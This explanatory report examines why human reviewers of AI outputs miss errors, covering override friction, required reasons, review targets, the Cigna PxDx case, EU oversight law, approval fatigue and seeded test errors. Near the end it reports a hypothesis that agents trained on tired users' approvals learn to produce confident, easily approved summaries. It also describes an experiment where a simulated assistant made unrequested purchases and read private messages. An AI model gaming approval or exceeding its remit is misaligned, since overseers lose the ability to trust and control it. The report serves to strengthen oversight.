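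They also did better on a later question without help, making 34% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% for questions where they had learned only whether their answer was right. In two similar experiments, people learned no more from seeing a recommendation with its explanation, or from answering first, than from this simple feedback. People apparently have to use the explanation to learn from it. But the AI was always right, so these experiments couldn't test whether people would catch its errors.

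*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports an experiment in which 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's verdict and evidence showing how strongly features such as age and location counted for or against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the verdict. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without a verdict.

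| | Verdict and its evidence | Same evidence, verdict hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave another answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the study | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

This is the best evidence that changing what is on the screen can replace an extra step. Hiding the verdict reduced overreliance by about 20 percentage points. Showing the evidence for every price avoided most of the underreliance that came with only hiding the verdict, and gave the best match between people's confidence and their accuracy. In written comments from another 95 people, those who saw evidence for a single unnamed price often ignored it, apparently because they couldn't tell what it supported.

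The times didn't differ reliably, but they varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of ten seconds per house, which would matter in a queue. Errors are also rare in a working queue, so reviewers have many more right outputs to reject by mistake. At the measured rates, showing evidence with every answer would help reviewers of the invented queue reject about 10 more of the 50 wrong outputs, but they would also reject 63 more of the 950 right ones. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, although the right answer was high.

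Hiding the verdict also means the reviewer has to choose an answer rather than accept or override one. The system then compares that answer with its own. This is manageable when the choice is keep or remove, but much harder for a drafted clinical note or a code change, where the reviewer is reviewing the AI's output itself. Researchers also combine the variants, as in *Graphionale* (2026), where people answer first, then see the AI's reasoning without its answer and decide again.

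### Placing the evidence above the verdict

A gentler option is to put the evidence above the AI's verdict, so that a reviewer reading from the top forms an impression before seeing it. This adds no words or interaction steps. No published experiment appears to have tested this by changing only the order of evidence and verdict on a single review screen.

The closest test, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), presented information in stages. In it, 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading the description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and once more after reading the other. The researchers had edited some summaries to make them positive or negative. By the study's estimates, a summary moved opinions of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only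 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

These results favour putting the evidence first, but the stages produced part of the effect. People had to rate the product before they could go on, which is a form of answering first. On a single screen, a reviewer can skip straight to a coloured verdict at the bottom. The heart-sound trial is also a reason for caution, because physicians who saw the verdict before the evidence did no worse overall than those who heard the recording and answered first.

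Layout can change where people look, but in the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues, acceptance did not change when gaze shifted. Putting evidence higher on the screen may get more people to look at it without changing many decisions.

Showing the evidence before the verdict is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort. For the football post, the screen could show the post, then "Account history: mostly match fixtures", and below that "Remove: threat of violence" beside the buttons. The moderator would probably see the account history before the verdict and could use it to override the verdict. The order can help only if the decisive fact is on the screen, and including that fact probably matters more than where it appears.

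A platform could answer the question by randomly assigning reviewers to one layout or the other and comparing catch rates and review times. It would need about 390 wrong outputs per layout to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. At the hypothetical error rate of 5%, that means about 8,000 items per layout.

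## The controls for overriding

A moderator who sees "Account history: mostly match fixtures" has grounds to override the removal of the football post. Whether the post stays up also depends on how much work the override takes. If accepting the removal takes one keystroke but overriding it opens a form with a policy category, a severity rating and a comment box, a moderator with a long queue may accept a removal they believe is wrong.

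### How effort changes the decision

Let r be the reviewer's certainty that the AI is wrong, L the loss from a wrong final decision in seconds of work, and c the extra seconds that overriding takes compared with accepting. Assume for now that a wrong override costs as much as a missed error. Accepting then has an expected cost of r × L, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − r) × L + c. Overriding is the cheaper choice when r × L > (1 − r) × L + c, which simplifies to

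(2r − 1) × L > c

or r > 1/2 + c / (2L). In an invented example, L is 100 seconds. With a 25-second override form, the reviewer should override only when at least 62.5% sure that the AI is wrong. With a 2-second control, 51% is enough.

Suppose a reviewer doubts the AI's answer on 40 items in a queue of 1,000. The reviewer is 90% sure that the AI is wrong on 20 of them and 60% sure on the other 20. If the reviewer's confidence is accurate, the AI is wrong on 18 items in the first group and 12 in the second.

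| Invented queue with 50 errors | 25-second form | 2-second control |
|---|---|---|
| Items overridden | 20 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 30 |
| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 10 |
| Time spent overriding | 500 s | 80 s |
| Cost of missed errors and wrong overrides | 3,400 s | 3,000 s |
| Total cost | 3,900 s | 3,080 s |

The quicker override control raises the catch rate from 36% to 60% without changing what the reviewer sees. About half of the saving comes from better decisions and half from less form-filling.

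The form can deter overrides even when stakes are high, because reviewers spend the 25 seconds themselves, while most of the loss from a wrong decision falls on the person who wrote the post, the patient or the employer. If a wrong decision wasted an hour of work and the reviewer felt the full loss, the form would move the threshold only to 50.3%. But a reviewer who feels only a tenth of the 100-second loss acts as if L were 10. With the 2-second control, this reviewer overrides once they are 60% sure. With the form, they never override, even when certain, because 25 seconds is more than the 10-second loss they feel.

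The two mistakes often waste different amounts of time. If a missed error wastes M seconds and a wrong override wastes W seconds, the condition becomes r > (W + c) / (M + W). When M is 300 and W is 100, the threshold is 25.5% with the quick control and 31% with the form.

The best argument for some friction is that reviewers can be overconfident. If the AI were wrong on only 8 of the 20 items where the reviewer feels 60% sure it is wrong, the form would prevent 12 wrong overrides but leave 8 errors uncorrected. An employer can check a sample of overrides to find out whether reviewers are overconfident.

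Only the difference in effort between accepting and overriding matters, so adding steps before accepting also shifts the threshold. If accepting took 10 seconds longer than overriding, the threshold in the first example would fall to 45%, and the reviewer would save effort by overriding some outputs that are probably right.

### Buttons, defaults and corrections

Several parts of the control affect c.

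| Part of the control | Slow version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Default choice | Accept preselected, override in a menu | Two equal buttons, neither preselected |
| Correction | Reject the invoice and enter it again | Edit the wrong amount where it stands |
| Partial acceptance | Accept or reject the whole draft | Accept or reject each change |
| Undo | Ask a supervisor to reopen the item | One key that reverses a recent decision |
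| Referral | Describe the item in an email | One key that sends the item and its evidence |

A preselected choice saves a moment on most items, but reviewers can confirm it without thinking. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert that appeared when primary care physicians opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Orders for a drug and a blood test were preselected, and physicians could accept them, override the alert with a reason, or ask for a reminder at the next visit. The alert was produced by fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the physicians faced much the same choice as a reviewer.

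Across 1,243 alerts, physicians overrode 59.6% and deferred 14.6%. Accepting an alert only placed its orders in a basket, and physicians later signed about a third of them. The ticked boxes clearly didn't lead most physicians to accept. Still, four signed drug orders appear to have been mistakes. One patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote that they had never taken it.

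The basket let physicians change their minds before anything happened. A review queue can do the same without a second click if it holds each decision for ten minutes before it takes effect and lets the reviewer reverse it with one key. In a hypothetical queue with 960 acceptances, a 2-second confirmation box on each would take 32 minutes in total, while reversing ten decisions at 5 seconds each would take less than a minute. An undo key helps only if reviewers notice the mistake in time, which can happen when a later item, such as a second post from the same football club, changes how they read an earlier one.

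Correction in place matters most when the output is more than a choice between two labels. A clerk who finds one wrong amount on an invoice can type over it in a few seconds, and the log then records both the error and the right answer. The drawback is that the clerk keeps everything else the AI produced. The developers who started from ChatGPT's review comments found few faults beyond those it had listed, and a clerk who starts from a filled-in invoice could likewise overlook other errors. If the log doesn't count edits as overrides, the system will also look more accurate than it is.

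Partial acceptance lets reviewers reject a bad element without losing the good ones. In the nurse-scheduling study, staff typically accepted four or five of the six suggested changes, which they couldn't have done with a single button. The kidney alert also let physicians decline individual orders, but it combined drug advice with an optional specialist consultation, and nobody signed an order for the consultation. Samal and colleagues think separate alerts might have worked better, because the start of a visit is a poor time to suggest a referral.

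Referring an item to a colleague makes sense when accepting and overriding are both risky. Suppose that sending the item takes 2 seconds and the colleague then takes 60 seconds to settle it correctly, for a total of 62. If either mistake loses 100 seconds, referral is never the best choice, because choosing at random loses only 50 seconds on average. If either mistake loses 300 seconds, referral loses the least time on average whenever the reviewer is between about 21% and 80% sure that the AI is wrong.

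Referral shouldn't be much easier than overriding, though, or reviewers will use it to avoid the form. Physicians had to give a reason to override the kidney alert but not to defer it, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some deferred as a workaround. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the physician deferred again at the next visit.

### Required reasons

A stated reason lets whoever handles an appeal know what the reviewer saw, and it can reveal a fault that affects many items. Having to give a reason may also make a careless reviewer think again. *Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* recommends that health systems consider requiring reasons for antibiotic prescriptions. For the purpose of controlling antibiotic use, it treats a prescription without a reason as equivalent to an inappropriate one.

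Older trials from the same field show that a required reason can change decisions. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection saw a summary of the guideline and a box for a justification. If they left the box empty, the patient's record would state that they had given no justification. The pilot found no clear effect, but a larger trial published in 2016 did. According to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to justify their antibiotic orders, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, puts the net effect at 7 percentage points. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral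 Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose again after the prompts stopped.

This is good evidence that having to give a reason discourages people from overriding a recommendation. That is desirable only if the recommendation is right often enough. The pilot's alert did not appear for patients whose other illnesses exempted them from the guideline, so most of the orders that triggered it were probably mistakes. But in the base example of a review queue, 25 of the reviewer's 40 overrides were correct. If a reason field deterred half of the correct overrides and half of the wrong ones, it would let through 12 or 13 more errors and save 7 or 8 correct outputs. Even before counting the time spent typing, that would be worthwhile only if a wrong override did at least 1.7 times as much harm as a missed error.

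The recorded reasons for overriding are often uninformative too. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. The system required physicians to choose from a menu, but 37.7% of the time they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". Another 43.4% of the entries were "Physician Approved Override", which is no more informative. Physicians typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "Gjgfh".

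An override can be appropriate even when the typed reason is empty. Two pharmacists examined 307 of the alerts and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. The sample took similar numbers from most alert types, so that figure doesn't describe all 4.2 million. The pharmacists judged nearly 87% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, compared with 62% for drug allergies and 43% for newly recorded allergies. No one could have found the dangerous overrides by reading the typed reasons.

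A plausible reason for an override can also be untrue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, found that the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. Patients' records showed that clinicians had done the monitoring for only 35.5% of the appropriate overrides with that reason. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and explained it in 18 of those cases.

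Reasons typed into the kidney alert were more mixed. Some would have helped a designer immediately, such as "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) or a note that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended type of drug. One physician typed "x", and another asked for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

A faster design puts the reason on the override button. The football post could have buttons labelled "Keep: sports banter" and "Keep: quotation" beside "Remove", so that one press records both the decision and the reason. Reviewers may still pick whichever label is nearest, so the platform would need a sample of fuller reasons to check the labels against. If the 25-second form appeared after a random one in ten overrides, and the others took 2 seconds, an override would take 4.3 seconds on average and the threshold in the first example would be about 52%.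 Asking for reasons on some acceptances too would avoid singling out disagreement.

### Targets and audits

An employer can discourage overrides without changing the screen. If supervisors check every override but hardly any acceptances, a reviewer might treat a wrong override as a loss of 100 seconds and a missed error as a loss of 25. By the general formula, that reviewer should override only when at least 82% sure, even if the control takes only 2 seconds to use. Auditing a random sample of acceptances would partly correct this imbalance.

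Limits on the number of overrides are cruder. Reviewers of the invented queue who may override at most 2% of items can catch no more than 20 of the 50 errors, however good the evidence on the screen. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, advises managers not to rely on a single override rate, because an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. The kidney alert results support this advice. Physicians overrode most of the alerts, yet took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% where physicians never saw the alert. Many had apparently followed the alert's recommendations later, outside the alert.

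Extra seconds spent overriding matter more when reviewers have speed targets. According to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for public health insurance, dashboards at the American health insurer Cigna in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance and two to five minutes for most drug requests. One doctor recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do the cases well in four minutes. These targets cover the whole decision, and the article doesn't measure how they affected disagreement with a computer's output. A 25-second override form would use about a tenth of a four-minute target. In a queue that allows 9 seconds per item, it would use the time for nearly three other items.

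### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's faster process for small claims became the best-known example of human review in name only. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the software, PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compared the diagnosis on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

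At that rate, two months of review took about 100 hours. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. To disagree with a single denial, a doctor would presumably have had to take it out of the batch and open the file, which is far more work than signing. Doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

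Few errors would have come back to Cigna's doctors, since the company estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test.

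Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and, in a July 2023 statement, described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna, 2023). Its fuller reply adds that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, applies only after treatment and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Cigna also says that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match. The 94% figure is relevant to the software's overall accuracy, but it is little evidence of how well the remaining 6% were reviewed, and those were the claims on which a doctor's judgement was supposed to count.

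Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to proceed. At that stage, a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the order doesn't establish what happened at Cigna, but its reasoning is relevant to override controls. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the court held that a director who merely "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision does not fulfil that promise. On a claim under a California law that lets only licensed professionals deny such requests, the court also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each one allegedly cannot provide oversight.

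The court dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. It also dismissed the remaining claims of three plaintiffs, because Cigna's uncontested evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their bills. Other plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continued. In its answer of May 2025, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients proposed to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

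### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
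- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date applies to systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second to products such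 as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Annex III list, so the football moderator's screen would probably fall outside Article 14.

Article 14 does not require overriding to be as quick as accepting. A 25-second form still lets the reviewer override, though it would be hard to defend as a protection against automation bias. Technical standards may eventually be more specific, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those requested for high-risk systems, on quality management.

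Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An employer can't escape the restriction by adding a token human reviewer. Under guidelines that EU regulators endorsed in 2018, oversight must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

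The regulators' criteria affect how a review screen should be designed. A loan officer whose manager questions every override may lack authority in practice, and one who sees only a score and two buttons cannot consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, so a nine-second decision might meet the criteria if the screen shows the few facts that matter, but even two minutes might not be enough without them.

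## What happens after many reviews in a row

Most of the experiments described so far tested people on a few dozen items, but a moderator may judge hundreds of posts in a shift. The hundredth post's cue, such as "Account history: mostly match fixtures", appears in the same place and typeface as the previous 99, nearly all of which accompanied correct outputs. Reviewers may stop checking under these conditions for at least three reasons.

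| Explanation | What weakens checking | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same kind of prompt over and over | A prompt that looks different |
| Fatigue | Long or demanding work | A break |
| Reasonable response | Learning that errors are rare | More frequent or more costly errors |

Habituation means responding less to something as it is repeated, regardless of its content. Reviewers can also reasonably check less, since the reading rule implies that checking gains little when the AI is nearly always right. Writers on AI agents often call all of these "approval fatigue". The term is unhelpful because a break won't change the behaviour of a reviewer who has correctly worked out that checking isn't worth the effort.

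### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of how people respond to repeated prompts. Overriding a drug alert is the quick way to continue with a prescription, so a high override rate in a hospital corresponds to a high acceptance rate in a review queue.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Physicians in those studies overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. The table gives the ranges for five kinds of alert.

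| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Patient's old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are wide partly because each study set its own standard for an appropriate override. But many overrides were clearly sound. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified acting before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, physicians had already dealt with the problem or it wasn't relevant. Inappropriate overrides can still do harm. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, more than a quarter of them put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

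The best evidence for habit comes from an alert about urinary catheters at a hospital campus in Singapore. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 66,049 of these alerts, shown to 1,152 physicians from the day the hospital introduced the alert. Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts, and dismissed 73% of them within three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds on the 60th.

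The researchers gave each physician a habit score, H, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With an α of 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.65 and twenty raise it to 0.88. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were about 64% to 81% higher.

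The score is a running average of past dismissals, though, so a habit and a good reason that persists can produce the same score. A dismissed alert came back whenever a physician reopened the patient's record, and each patient triggered more than 30 alerts on average. A physician who had already decided that the catheter should stay didn't need to read the alert again. Physicians may also have become faster partly because they learned where the button was.

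Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

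These results suggest that repeated, useless prompts do more damage than a heavy workload or how long a prompt has been in use. They don't rule out fatigue, because you can't tell much from a yearly total about how tired a clinician is at the end of a shift. Other studies do show that clinicians respond less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, overrides rose over 18 months, and rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

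### Ranking alerts by severity

Many hospitals tier their alerts, ranking them by severity so that physicians can tell which ones deserve attention. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, based on data from 2004. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiering, but only 34% at the one without it. Other differences between the hospitals could have contributed to this gap, and the 100% rate may mean that the software didn't let anyone continue past those alerts.

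*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of the 38,409 "very severe" alerts that its software produced between 2019 and 2021. About half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Prescribers had little reason to treat this category as special when so few of its alerts warranted a change.

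Experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* considered tiering alerts one of the most important ways to reduce overrides, but the field had not agreed on how many levels to use. More than a decade later, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, still cites only single-site studies showing that tiering is feasible. Similarly, reviewers will probably keep responding to an amber stripe in a review queue only if a good share of the items it marks turn out to be wrong.

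### Permission prompts from a coding agent

Programmers who use coding agents face a similar stream of prompts, because many agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, and that 62% have at some point bypassed the permission system or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command.

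Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

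Suppose a reviewer works through 1,000 items with 50 errors spread evenly among them, and starts with a catch rate of 50%. If the catch rate fell to about 15% after the first 50 items, the same proportional drop as in the trial, the reviewer would catch about 8 errors instead of 25. A designer who tested the screen on only 50 items would not see this drop.

The trial's figures may well not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. This was true, because approving the planted prompt never ran the dangerous command. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

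Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a 50th prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared. The company also has an interest in the result, because it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. It published the trial in an announcement that the automatic check would replace most prompts by default.

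An independent trial on people's own projects would be much better evidence. But the overall catch rate was so low that working programmers could triple it and still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

The trial can't show why the testers missed them. By the 50th prompt, a tester had seen the same kind of box many times, had been working for a while, and had good evidence that the prompts were harmless, and these could each explain it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed much quicker changes. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

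Those counts are small, but a single correct task is too short for fatigue or habituation to set in, and it is very weak evidence that the agent has become reliable. People may be responding to the error rate, as in the reasonable account, but judging it from far too few recent tasks. In earlier interviews for the same project, one user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

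Programmers report a mix of selective care and habit in how they handle permission prompts. In a survey of 107 practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An interviewee who sometimes turned the prompts off complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

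### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's users behave very differently when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. One explanation is that a plan describes the intended work, so a programmer can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt often shows a single line of code without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that the most common prompts, for single commands, give users the least information.

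But plans differ from commands in other ways. They are rarer, so users get less used to them. They usually come at the start of a task, when the user is still thinking about what they want. They also need changes more often. If 40% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, careful reviewers would produce roughly the observed rates even if both displays were equally good.

Users may also reject a plan to give further instructions, not because they caught an error. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, which would make such figures easier to interpret. Still, the 39% makes it hard to argue that users have stopped disagreeing with the agent altogether. To find out how much the display matters, a researcher could plant errors in both plans and commands, or show the same commands with and without a plain description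 of their effects.

### Whether fewer decisions are enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", a problem that goes beyond the number of prompts. People using an agent are trying to get work done while also checking actions that arrive faster than anyone can follow. Frequent approval dulls their attention. Over a longer period, people who let the agent do the work lose practice in the skills they need to judge its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this worry about automation in 1983.

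They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and ending targets that reward volume.

The argument about attention has the strongest support, including from Anthropic's trial. The argument about lost skills relies more on evidence from other kinds of automation and on self-reports, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. A decline within one session doesn't show that anyone has become less skilled.

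The opposing view is that people can oversee agents well if they make fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes approval of every action as already under strain. It reports that several sources now favour graduated autonomy, in which the operator chooses the kind of oversight based on the task's length and stakes. One version is to approve a plan instead of each step. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents finish a unit of work before presenting it for review, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether such changes are enough.

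An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry gives some reason to doubt it. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. For another, an AI model let through the actions it classified as safe and sent the rest to the participants. Those in the third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

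| | Every action | AI filter first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set rules received far fewer prompts but stopped fewer unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. With the AI filter, seven of the ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 for the first group, but people were no better at stopping them.

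Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. And 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show how fewer prompts would affect someone on their 200th. It does show that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful with those that remain.

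Unrelated items in a queue are also hard to combine into larger decisions. A moderator can't approve a single plan covering 1,000 posts by different people. Batching the posts would reduce the number of decisions, but reviewers could end up approving items without checking each one, as with Cigna's practice of signing 50 denials at a time.

### Seeded test errors

If errors are too rare to keep reviewers alert, an employer can mix known mistakes, called seeded test errors, into the queue. Reviewers then usually get a message saying whether they caught them. Airports have long done this in X-ray screening, with software that projects pictures of weapons onto images of real bags, and many countries require it. The method also identifies screeners who need more training.

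People often miss rare targets even when looking for them is their only task, which is the reason for seeding. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In later work, forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the problem, which is another argument against adding delays to a review screen.

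*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested seeding with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the session, helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took slightly longer to decide that there was no target (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

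In further experiments, students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the seeded displays. Eye tracking suggested that seeding drew people's attention to features of the seeded letter but didn't make them inspect more of the display. A moderator who keeps finding seeded sports banter may therefore get better at spotting banter but not quotations, and an employer can only seed the kinds of error it already knows about.

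Other results are less favourable. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. Seeding may still be useful, because a second reader roughly doubles the labour. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected weapons look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

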